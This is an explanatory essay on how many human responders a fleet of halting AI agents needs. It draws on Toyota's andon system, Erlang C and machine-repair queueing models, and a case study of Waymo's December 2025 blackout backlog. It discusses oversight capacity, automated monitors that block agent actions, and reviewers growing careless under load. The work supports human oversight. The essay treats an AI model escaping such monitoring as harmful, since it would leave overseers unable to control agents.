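# Who answers when many AI agents halt at once: responder capacity in the andon model

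## How does Toyota make sure that someone answers every pull?

Andon is the signalling system on Toyota's assembly lines. The Japanese word once meant a paper lantern, but in a factory it means a lit board that shows where there is a problem so that someone can go and help. Workers trigger the signal with a cord or a button, and machines trigger it through sensors. Each use of the signal is a pull, even when it comes from a button or a sensor.

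In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose son later founded Toyota, built a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota calls this principle jidoka. Its main benefit is that one person can look after several machines, because nobody has to stand and watch each one.

The same arrangement could suit AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through long tasks with little supervision. One person can look after many agents if each agent stops and asks whenever it meets something it cannot or should not settle alone. This works only if somebody responds. On Toyota's line, a particular person standing a few steps away responds, but it is far from obvious who would do so if thousands of agents asked for help within the same few minutes.

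### One pull from start to finish

A Toyota line keeps moving while people work on it. Each worker has one stretch of the line and a set time, called the takt time, to finish the job on each car. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Team Leaders* (2025), an AI-written summary of a webinar transcript, uses 60 seconds as its example. Christoph Roser says on his manufacturing site, AllAboutLean, that cars are usually one to two minutes apart.

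If a part does not fit, the worker pulls the cord, which lights a lamp with the station's number on a large board. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, the supervisor then hurries to the station while the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job. If the supervisor has not dealt with the problem by then, the line stops; otherwise, the car moves on to the next station.

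Many descriptions wrongly say that the line stops at every pull, including Willis (2015), *The Andon Cord*, an essay for software engineers, and the main text of Toyota UK's *Andon*. In the comments under *Andon*, the company tells a reader that the leader first gets some time to address the issue. According to the booklet, this delay lets the supervisor solve the problem before the line stops, and keeps the stations in step if the line does have to halt.

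The delay also gives the leader a deadline. The car's position on the line determines how long the caller can wait, so nobody has to judge it. With a takt time of 60 seconds, a worker who pulls 20 seconds into the cycle leaves 40 seconds before the line stops. A leader who needs 15 seconds to walk over then has 25 seconds to fix the problem. If the worker pulls at second 50, the line will almost certainly stop, at least briefly.

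If the leader never turns up, the line stops anyway. In a comment under *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* on Lean Blog, the blog's writer, Mark Graban, explains that stopping is the default and somebody has to act to prevent it. He was replying to a former Ford employee who had described Ford's copy of the system, which had one button to call the leader and another to stop the line. With two buttons, an unanswered call leaves the line running until someone presses the second one, and without a stopped line, management doesn't notice that nobody came.

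Leaders usually answer a pull before the line stops. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit during which workers pulled cords almost constantly and the line stopped once. Ballé (2015), in *How and Where Should I Start Using Andons?*, says there is probably at least one pull an hour on any segment of a Toyota line. Nearly all the pulls he saw came from workers who were running late, and the leader took over a small piece of the job until the worker caught up. Only one pull involved a real doubt about the quality of a part. So the typical pull is minor, and a competent leader can presumably answer it in well under a minute.

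### The person who comes

Toyota ideally has one team leader for every four or five workers, and that leader is the first to respond to a pull, according to Jeffrey Liker, who has written a series of books on Toyota, in an interview for Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024). Jamie Bonini, who heads the Toyota centre that teaches the company's methods to other organisations, puts the ratio at one leader for every four to six workers in Lean Blog's *The Most Misunderstood Role in the Toyota Production System* (2026). A group leader oversees four or five team leaders and so is responsible for 20 to 25 workers, according to Taninecz's *The Role of Lean Team Leader* (2026).

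The sources are less precise about response times. Bonini says the leader arrives within eight seconds of a pull. Roser says it takes about fifteen, with the leader usually no more than fifty feet away. Neither offers timing data. Bonini's number is probably the standard Toyota holds its leaders to, while Roser's seems to be an observer's estimate. The difference matters little because both times fit within a one-minute cycle.

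The leader is "offline", with no station and no cars to build. Bonini concedes that this looks like 25% overhead to a finance department. In return, the leader keeps output going by responding to pulls, finds the root causes of problems, trains new workers, and writes and checks the standardized work, which is the exact method for each job.

Takehiko Harada's book *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno*, which Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* discusses at length, shows most clearly how these duties fit together. (The first andon, by Harada's account, was on an engine machining line and probably had a button instead of a cord.) Standardized work is easy to write for someone who repeats the same job every minute, but much harder for the people who support the line, because they cannot know when or where the next problem will come. Somebody asked Ohno, the engineer who built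 up Toyota's production system, what their standard should be. Harada summarizes the answer as "When it flashes, go."

Harada then warns against giving the leader production work when no lamp is flashing, because a leader in the middle of a production job cannot walk away from it at once. The caller waits and falls further behind, and one problem grows into several. Harada wants the leader to spend quiet spells investigating the causes of earlier pulls instead. Toyota's reserve of time therefore consists of useful work that the leader can drop the moment a lamp lights up.

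Ford had a stop cord before Toyota did, but it didn't send someone to every stop. *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford's River Rouge Plant in 1931* (Baudin, 2013) quotes Edwin Norwood's 1931 description of the system. Any worker could stop the conveyor immediately by pulling an overhead cord or throwing a switch. Ford expected workers to do this when, for instance, material came at them too fast. A light then came on in a glass-walled control room, where an operator watched the clock. If an all's-well signal came back within two minutes, the operator sounded a siren and restarted the line. If not, the mechanic for that section went to look.

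Under Ford's rule, the mechanic is called only for problems that last two minutes, so people on the spot clear the shorter ones themselves. One mechanic can then serve a long stretch of conveyor. But the conveyor stands still the whole time, and a worker who needs help waits two minutes before anyone sets out, which loses two cars on a line that builds one a minute. Toyota pays for extra people so that it loses fewer cars. Anyone with few responders and a great many AI agents is, at least at first, in Ford's position.

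### What the design depends on

Practitioners insist most on small teams. According to Bonini, the right team size depends on how quickly the leader can reach a caller, how many problems come up and how hard they are, and how skilled the workers and the leader are. A product launch may call for smaller teams because it brings many problems. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's webinar, he says he cannot think of a case in which leaders with larger teams managed all four duties. This is one man's judgement, and his job is to promote the method, but he has seen hundreds of organisations try. Roser reports that in many Western plants the first responder covers twenty to thirty workers or more and also has paperwork to do. Installing a cord is not enough to get workers to pull it. In 2007, workers at a Toyota plant reportedly pulled the cord about a thousand times as often as workers at a Ford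 plant that also had one.

Toyota also staffs for the pulls it expects. Willis retells a story from Mike Rother's book *Toyota Kata* about a plant where pulls fell from 1,000 a shift to 700. The chief executive called everyone together and treated the drop as a problem, reasoning that a plant with the staff to handle 1,000 pulls ought to be getting 1,000. Willis has the story second-hand, and he is also the writer who says that every pull stops the line, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But 1,000 pulls over an eight-hour shift is about two a minute across the plant, which is consistent with what visitors describe. The reserve is not large, so when a leader fills in for an absent worker, the leader of the next team has to cover both teams.

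Such a small reserve is enough because pulls mostly happen independently. Suppose each worker in a team of five pulls about once an hour, at unrelated times, and the leader needs a minute to answer each pull. When one worker pulls, the chance that any of the other four pulls during that minute is about 6 per cent. If a single cause makes all five pull at once, four of them have to wait, however good the leader is. Ballé's observations suggest why this is rare on a settled line. Nearly every call came from a worker who had fallen behind on his or her own job.

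Roser says that when Toyota opens a plant, the assembly line probably stops more than it runs for the first few weeks. This is the closest Toyota comes to a mass halt, and the company has no special way to avoid it. The line stands still while people fix the causes, and the stops become fewer over some months. When a line stops completely, the other workers on it have nothing to do and can come and help, so the number of responders rises when the need is greatest. A halted AI agent doesn't free anyone to help, unless agents can answer one another's pulls.

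The leader must also be able to repair what went wrong. Toyota's team leaders are nearly always former workers who know every job in the team, and they write the standards, so they can change a method that is at fault. Michelle Thomas, who spent more than 33 years at Toyota, told the audience at Bonini's talk about a defect that came back to her three times as a team leader, with the same worker each time. Her first two fixes had been temporary. Liker's chapter *Build a Culture of Stopping to Fix Problems* begins with Ohno's rule that a problem found by stopping the line should be fixed by the next morning, because a plant that makes a car every minute will otherwise have the same problem again. In practice, leaders seem to have longer, and one who has found no solution after about five days passes the problem up to the group leader. In either case, the repair keeps the number of pulls low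 enough for one person to handle, because a responder who can only tell the worker to carry on will get the same call again.

Finally, stopping has to be safe. Stopping the line doesn't harm a half-built car, but Toyota loses production, which can be expensive. A guide on the Takaoka visit spoke of choosing between a $1 million loss now and a $10 million loss later. Toyota can calculate such a loss in advance and decide to accept it. Some stations, however, can't wait for the fixed position. One commenter on Lean Blog, who writes as someone familiar with Toyota's equipment, describes a second kind of stop that shuts the line down immediately where the machinery must not travel any further. It is harder to say in general what a safe stop is for software agents. An agent that halts while drafting a report causes a short delay, but one that halts halfway through moving a customer database may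 leave both the old and new copies unusable.

### Pulls and permission prompts

For an AI agent, a pull is a request for help or authority that the agent sends to a responder, a person or program whose job is to answer it. For example, an agent processing refunds might find that the company's written policy contradicts a manager's instruction. It would then stop that part of the work, which is called a halt, and ask which to follow.

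A permission prompt looks much the same on the responder's screen but has a different cause. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder. The software around the agent holds the command back and asks the user to approve or refuse it, because someone decided in advance that deletions need approval, whether or not anything is wrong. The agent had no doubts and did not ask for anything. The nearest equivalent at Toyota would be a cord that triggered automatically every time a worker picked up a drill. Toyota's sensors do trigger the andon without a worker, but they react to a fault, such as a part that fails to move through its section of the line.

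The answers also differ. A prompt can be answered yes or no because the only question is whether one action may proceed. Answering a pull may mean supplying a missing fact, choosing between two policies or granting wider authority, and sometimes a person has to go and repair whatever caused it. In that respect, a pull is much closer to what a Toyota team leader deals with.

As of October 2026 there seems to be no public record of large numbers of language-model agents halting and calling for help at the same time. Permission prompts are common, however, and they take up the same people's attention as pulls do, so how someone treats the fortieth prompt of the day is decent evidence of how they would treat the fortieth pull. This evidence is likely to mislead in two directions. A yes or no takes less time than a real answer, so figures from prompts will overstate how many agents responders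 could cover if the agents were sending pulls. But people may grow careless faster with prompts, because many of them concern harmless actions, whereas a pull at least means that the agent has noticed a problem.

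## How many agents can a team of responders cover?

A Toyota team leader with five workers who each pull the cord about once an hour spends about five minutes of the hour, or 8 per cent, answering them. People who answer AI agents will probably be much busier. Queueing theory, which began with telephone engineers working out how many lines an exchange needed, deals with how busy they can get before agents have to wait.

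The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of pulls that reach the team per hour. One responder can give $\mu$ answers per hour, so the service time, or the average length of an answer, is $1/\mu$ hours. Multiplying the arrival rate by the service time gives the offered load, $a = \lambda/\mu$, which is the average number of responders the pulls keep busy. Dividing the load by the number of responders, $c$, gives the utilisation, $\rho = a/c$, which is the share of each responder's time spent answering.

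An imaginary company has 2,000 agents, and each pulls the andon cord once in every ten hours of work. Answering a pull takes a responder six minutes, including the time to read what the agent has been doing. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The team gets 200 pulls an hour and each responder can answer ten, so the load is 20 responders' worth of work.

Twenty responders would be enough if a pull arrived exactly every 18 seconds and every answer took exactly six minutes. In practice, some minutes bring no pulls and others bring eight. A responder who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven, so a team with no slack falls behind and can't catch up.

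### The waiting formula

Erlang C, a formula named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives the chance that a pull finds every responder busy:

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

Each term in the sum stands for a situation in which $k$ responders are busy and at least one is free. The other term covers all the situations in which nobody is free. The mean wait follows from it:

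$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

The mean wait is the chance of having to wait divided by the team's spare capacity, which is the number of pulls it could answer in an hour minus the number it receives in an hour. As spare capacity approaches zero, the mean wait grows without limit.

With 21 responders, the imaginary company can give 210 answers an hour. Three pulls in four wait, and the mean wait over all pulls is 4.6 minutes. Adding one more responder cuts the mean wait to 1.7 minutes. With 25 responders, four pulls in five are answered at once and the mean wait is 15 seconds, about as long as a Toyota worker waits for a team leader. At least on an ordinary day, then, having five more responders than the load turns a hopeless queue into a good service.

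A small rise in pulls can use up the margin, though. If a team of 22 gets 10 per cent more pulls, the load rises to 22 and the formula no longer gives a finite wait. Some pulls also wait much longer than the average. With 21 responders, about one pull in seven waits more than ten minutes, while with 25, only about one in 300 waits as long as five.

All of this assumes that any responder can answer any agent. Suppose the company copied Toyota and gave each of its 25 responders a separate group of 80 agents. Each responder's workload would stay the same, but the mean wait would rise from 15 seconds to 24 minutes, because an agent would often wait for its own responder while others sat idle. Toyota can tie each leader to one team because pulls take up so little of the leader's time. Responders in the shared pool are busy 80 per cent of the time, which leaves each of them about 12 minutes an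 hour, in short gaps, to find out why agents keep pulling, compared with 55 minutes for the Toyota leader.

Erlang C also treats every answer as equally good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. At six minutes each, five actions take half an hour and 500 take 50 hours. To finish 500 in an eight-hour day, a single reviewer would have to spend less than a minute on each. The paper argues that the reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of actions grows. Erlang C would count the faster reviews as added capacity even if they were less reliable.

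### When the pulls come together

The formula's most dangerous assumption is that pulls arrive independently, meaning that one pull doesn't change the chance of another. A stream of independent pulls with a steady average rate is called a Poisson process. It's a reasonable description of 2,000 people phoning about unrelated problems.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates developers and coding agents working in short fixed periods called sprints. For each sprint, the simulation draws the number of requests for human help from a Poisson distribution. The average rises with the amount of work the agents complete and with technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change. Requests the developers don't have time for carry over to the next sprint. Technical debt is a mild shared cause because it makes every agent more likely to ask for help, but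 the model doesn't include events that make all the agents ask at once.

Assuming that pulls are independent makes large bursts look almost impossible. The imaginary company averages 20 pulls every six minutes. If pulls are independent, about one six-minute stretch in 19,000 would have 40 or more, or roughly one in a working year. The formula gives 2,000 pulls in six minutes a probability of effectively zero.

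But agents share models, passwords and services, so one problem can halt many of them at once. If the developer updates a model they all run on, they may all suddenly stop and ask about a type of instruction that none of them used to question. An expired password for a company database can, within minutes, halt every agent that uses the database. An outage at a payment service can halt every agent that handles refunds, much as a San Francisco blackout halted Waymo's driverless taxis. Two thousand human workers would differ in how soon they noticed the problem and whether they thought it worth reporting, but copies of one model with the same instructions would probably differ much less.

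Suppose all 2,000 agents pull at once. The 25 responders clear 250 pulls an hour, so the last agent waits about eight hours and the average agent about four. Just before this, the mean wait was 15 seconds, with the same team working at the same speed.

Hiring for the burst would be very expensive. The 2,000 answers add up to 200 hours of work, so it would take 200 responders to clear them in one hour. On an ordinary day pulls would occupy them for 10 per cent of their time. That is close to the utilisation of the Toyota leader, and even then the last agent would wait most of an hour. (If a single repair would release every agent, the work could be far less than 200 hours, but first somebody has to see that the pulls have one cause.)

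### Halted agents stop calling

Another error in applying Erlang C to a fleet of agents makes the queue look worse than it would be. The formula assumes that pulls keep arriving at 200 an hour however many agents have stopped, but an agent that has halted completely sends no new pulls while it waits for an answer.

The standard correction is the machine-repair model. Its original subject was a factory in which a few mechanics look after many machines, and a machine that has broken down can't break down again until somebody mends it. Let $N$ be the size of the fleet, $\nu$ the number of pulls per hour from one running agent, and $p_n$ the share of the time for which exactly $n$ agents are halted. Then

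$$(N-n)\,\nu\,p_n = \min(n+1,\,c)\,\mu\,p_{n+1}$$

The left side is how often the fleet goes from $n$ halted agents to $n+1$, and the right side is how often it goes from $n+1$ back to $n$. Over a long period the two must be equal. Applying the equation for every $n$ gives the distribution of the number of halted agents, and from that the mean wait. For the imaginary fleet, $N$ is 2,000, $\nu$ is 0.1 and $\mu$ is 10.

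| Responders | Mean wait by Erlang C | Mean wait in a fleet of 2,000 | Agents halted at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no limit | 9.9 hours | about 1,000 |
| 15 | no limit | 3.2 hours | about 500 |
| 20 | no limit | 8 minutes | about 45 |
| 21 | 4.6 minutes | 2.8 minutes | about 29 |
| 22 | 1.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes | about 24 |
| 25 | 15 seconds | 13 seconds | about 21 |

The correction hardly matters for a well-staffed team, but for an understaffed one it predicts a long queue that levels off rather than one that grows without limit. Ten responders can give 100 answers an hour, and 1,000 running agents send 100 pulls an hour, so the fleet settles at about 1,000 running agents, or half its total. The other half are halted, and each agent alternates between about ten hours of work and ten hours of waiting.

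The company is getting half the work it is paying for, but a manager could easily miss this. The queue is steady at a little under 1,000 and the responders are always busy, so someone who watched only for a growing queue would conclude that the team was coping.

The levelling-off also depends on not replacing halted agents. A factory can't instantly replace a machine that breaks down, but a company can start a new agent in seconds. If it replaces each halted agent to maintain its output, 2,000 agents stay running and pulls keep arriving at 200 an hour. The ten responders still answer only 100 an hour, so the queue grows by 100 every hour without limit, as in Erlang C.

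The machine-repair model also accounts for agents that pull again during recovery from a burst. When all 2,000 agents pull at once and 25 responders answer them in order, the agents answered early go back to work, and some of them pull again. By the time the last of the original 2,000 has an answer, eight hours later, about 620 agents have rejoined the queue. The queue returns to normal after nearly sixteen hours.

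Smaller bursts also last surprisingly long, because only spare capacity reduces a backlog. If 200 agents halt at once, on top of the usual traffic, 25 responders need about three hours to get back to normal. A team of 21, which handled ordinary days tolerably well, needs more than nine hours because it has room for only ten extra answers an hour.

### Fan-out, the robotics version

Researchers who study people controlling robots have their own measure of how many machines one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which is about commanding swarms of military robots, gives the formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

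$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a robot can go nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute, its fan-out is ten, because the operator can visit nine others before it needs help again.

Each agent in the imaginary fleet has a neglect time of ten hours and an interaction time of six minutes, which gives a fan-out of 101. Dividing 2,000 agents by 101 gives 19.8, so the formula gives a team of 20 responders. Under the machine-repair model, agents would then wait an average of eight minutes. Fan-out is an upper limit, reached when the operator is always busy and the robots take turns perfectly.

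*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, estimates how busy one operator would be if ten robots shared that operator. It multiplies the number of robots by the intervention time per robot and divides by the robot's running time. On the most demanding of four tasks, handling a test tube, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running, so ten robots would keep the operator busy 31 per cent of the time. The paper warns that such averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and it did not run ten robots together. Even if alerts were independent, roughly one in four would come while the operator was busy with another robot. If one fault stopped all ten, the last robot would have to wait for nine repairs.

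The interaction time should also include the time a person needs to regain context, which a company will miss if it times only the decision. An operator looking at a robot on a screen can often see at a glance that it is stuck in a corner, but someone who turns to an agent after three hours may have to read a long record of its work before the question makes sense. If this extra reading lengthens each answer in the example from six minutes to ten, the load rises from 20 to 33, a team of 25 can give only 150 answers an hour, and about 500 of the 2,000 agents are halted.

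Experiments with people have found a much lower fan-out than 101. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood asked people to assign goals to simulated robots in a search task and found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* mentions other work in which an operator commanded between eight and twelve robots. Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found some tasks with no such limit. Eight is therefore not a general limit, but it shows how quickly fan-out falls when the machines often need attention.

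The assumption that an agent needs help only once in ten hours may also be optimistic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of figures Anthropic published in early 2026, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for just over 45 minutes before stopping, even among the longest sessions. With a neglect time of 45 minutes and six minutes per answer, fan-out is 8.5, and the imaginary company needs about 235 responders instead of 20.

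That comparison is rough. An agent may stop because it has finished, which isn't a pull, and agents can now work for longer than they could at the start of the year. On the other hand, most sessions were shorter than the longest ones. The true interval between pulls could be ten times shorter than the example assumes, which would require almost ten times as many responders. A company should measure this interval before estimating how many responders it needs.

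### Setting the rules and the staff together

Companies can influence how often their agents send cases to a person by changing the rules for when to do so. In *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents in regulated businesses, Besanson (2026) argues that these rules and the number of people who will answer should be decided together. He starts from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. He reads "effective" to mean that operators are available when cases arrive, and he uses Erlang C to check whether they are.

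Besanson's main example is an agent that places purchase orders. The system sends any order of €50,000 or more to a manager and holds it for up to ten minutes awaiting a decision. A lower threshold would catch more orders, which raises $\lambda$, and the wait grows ever faster as utilisation approaches 100 per cent. Besanson compares the mean wait with the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still decide on an action or undo it without growing cost. If the wait is longer than the window, human oversight is only nominal, and the company has to hire, change the rule or block such orders outright. His system refuses any order that nobody can deal with in time.

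Besanson also simulated a purchasing agent, with two operators who took six minutes per case. The agent sent them about 160 cases for every 1,000 orders, which is 16 hours of work. A rival set of controls in the same simulation sent about 134, so the choice of controls changed the operators' workload by a fifth. The operators were busy about 42 per cent of the time, for which Erlang C gives a mean wait of 1.3 minutes. If the number of orders doubled, they would be busy 84 per cent of the time and the mean wait would be about 14 minutes, well outside the ten-minute window, so a small team gets little warning before waits become too long. Besanson stresses that the simulation is synthetic, so it can't show how real operators would behave.

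The central argument seems right that whoever writes a rule sending cases to people should also have to find the time those people need. But the test is too lenient, because it compares the window with the mean wait, and many cases wait longer than the mean. In the imaginary company with 21 responders, a mean wait of 4.6 minutes passes a ten-minute test, although one pull in seven is still waiting for a responder at the deadline. The test also leaves out the time taken to answer, which has to fit within the same ten minutes. If answers vary in length as Erlang C assumes, with a mean of six minutes, about one in five takes more than ten minutes even when a responder is free at once. A better test would require a set share of cases, say 99 per cent, to have a decision by the deadline.

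When the wait is too long, Besanson suggests tightening the rule so that the agent escalates earlier. This can backfire because, although it gives the operator more time on each case, he acknowledges that it also sends more cases to the same operators. He also mistakenly defines $\lambda$ as the rate for one agent, when the formula needs the total for all of them. Following his definition with 2,000 agents would underestimate the load by a factor of 2,000. And because the model assumes a Poisson process, which treats halts as independent, a team can pass his test and still leave agents waiting for hours when a shared tool fails.

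*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a simpler version of the same idea. A company sets a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracks measures such as the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This approach has the advantage of not assuming that arrivals are Poisson. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the waiting times above suggest that for a small team it should be well below full utilisation.

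### Thirty thousand agents

A fleet of 2,000 agents is no longer especially large. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform. If each pulled once in ten hours, they would send 3,000 pulls an hour, a load of 300 responders. With 45 minutes between pulls, the load would be about 3,500 responders.

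Under Erlang C, larger teams need proportionally fewer extra responders. With a load of 20, it took five extra responders to bring the mean wait down to 15 seconds, but with a load of 300, about ten are enough, because independent pulls even out better when there are more of them. Keeping 310 seats filled day and night would still take about 1,300 people on 40-hour weeks.

The saving disappears when many agents pull at once. If all 30,000 did, 310 responders would need nearly ten hours to reach the last one, compared with eight hours in the smaller fleet. If a tenth did, the larger team would need about twelve hours to return to normal, compared with about three for the smaller one. Staffing a large team efficiently for ordinary days removes most of the slack that would help it recover from a burst.

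Anthropic's figures also show how few cases such a company sends to people. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. At six minutes each, 50 cases take five hours a week. Reading all 100,000 transcripts at the same speed would take 10,000 hours, or 250 people working full time. Monitors raise these cases, so they aren't pulls, and the reported figures don't include how often the agents themselves stop and ask for help.

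Small error rates become large workloads at this scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. A billion harmless actions would produce ten million. If a person spent six minutes on each false alarm, answering them all would take a million hours, and about 1,300 responders would have to be working at every moment of the month just to handle them.

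Hiring can't easily keep up with this kind of growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses human review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. It distinguishes remedies that change how fast the load grows from those that change only its current size. Cutting the time per answer from six minutes to three, for example, would let the same team cover almost twice as many agents, but if the number of agents doubled every year, the improvement would last about a year.

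## What happened when Waymo's robotaxis all asked for help at once?

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, employs remote assistants who advise its cars but don't drive them. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it sends a request. An assistant replies with advice, which the software can follow or reject. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco led so many cars to send the same question that the assistants couldn't keep up. This is probably the best-documented case of machines with the same software requesting help faster than people could answer.

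### From noon to 5.55 pm

The blackout began with a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, and cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some traffic signals were already out at noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This check is a pull because the car's own uncertainty triggers it, though like a permission prompt it needs only a yes or no.

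The arrangement worked for about five hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. But at about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which made the traffic around them worse.

At 5.46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Nine minutes later, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. Lurie sent five such messages in three hours, so closing the service to new riders evidently didn't clear the streets at once.

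Waymo had some warning, because its own facilities had lost power and at about 3 pm it had already started to bring cars back. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, its managers said they kept the service running because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic and because Waymo didn't want to cut short trips with riders on board.

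### How many cars stalled

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its hearing summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. The number of stalls caused by unanswered checks is therefore lower than 1,593, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

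More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, someone had to retrieve the car. Some of these cars were parked out of traffic, and Waymo knew of only two that police or fire crews had moved. The city's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained at the hearing that her responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company.

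A few cars caused most of the serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 96 per cent success rate is a poor measure of such harm, because it counts a car stopped outside a fire station the same as one stopped on an empty side street.

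The city then struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. State law requires an answer within 30 seconds, according to Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing. Lurie had to contact the company's executives himself.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed down the hotline. It didn't explain why, but its remote assistance staff include a senior group, the Event Response Team, who deal with police, collisions and towing as well as with the cars. If the same group also handled hotline calls, the city was waiting for people who were already overwhelmed by requests from the cars. A backup line without its own staff is not much help during a surge.

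### An old rule and a larger fleet

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had few cars. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer told the regulator that the company had designed them "with a bias towards" asking. That was sensible at the time, because an unnecessary question took an assistant a few seconds and the checks had worked during smaller outages. By December 2025, Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in several cities and was still using the same rule for when to ask.

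Waymo published no figure for how many assistants were on duty that night. Two months later, it reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to a letter from Waymo to Senator Edward Markey, which his office released with letters from six competitors (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In the same letter, Waymo called operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential. Its representatives also declined to give the supervisors the ratio at the March hearing, although the figure of 70 came up there too.

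The published numbers make the backlog harder to understand. Suppose each check took an assistant 30 seconds, a high estimate since Waymo says such exchanges typically last only seconds. Each stopped car waits with one question, so the queue could have held at most 829 questions, which 70 assistants would have cleared in about six minutes. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a check within a single hour, the work would have occupied only 58 assistants.

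So the total headcount doesn't explain the queue unless the answers took far longer than usual or the cars asked repeatedly. Most of the 70 may instead have been unavailable. They also serve other cities, and Waymo's system sends each request only to someone certified to answer that type. If ten people had been free and certified for dark signals, clearing 829 questions would have taken over 40 minutes. Waymo hasn't published how many were.

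Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another explanation before Waymo gave its own. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are often inadequate, and that a badly run queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of people alone would. He also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who responds to a car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until someone frees the car in front. Smith called this speculation, but it fits the arithmetic better than a simple shortage does.

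Waymo's staffing method leaves it exposed to the same problem. It told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough assistants, and that it expects to adjust staffing as its cars need less help per mile. But if better software halves ordinary requests and Waymo halves the team to match, a blackout could still trigger requests from every car, with half as many assistants to answer them.

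### What Waymo changed

Most of Waymo's remedies reduce the number of questions. The company can now tell its cars that the signals in a region are dark because of a blackout. Those cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On 20 December, service continued for almost an hour after the surge began, so an alert at 5 pm could have saved much of that time if somebody had acted on it.

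Marking the region in effect answers several hundred identical questions at once and costs far less than hiring more assistants, but the cars lose a second opinion in the conditions Waymo designed it for. Whether that matters depends on how often assistants used to say no, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. If they approved nearly every crossing, the checks mostly caused delay. Assistants could also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

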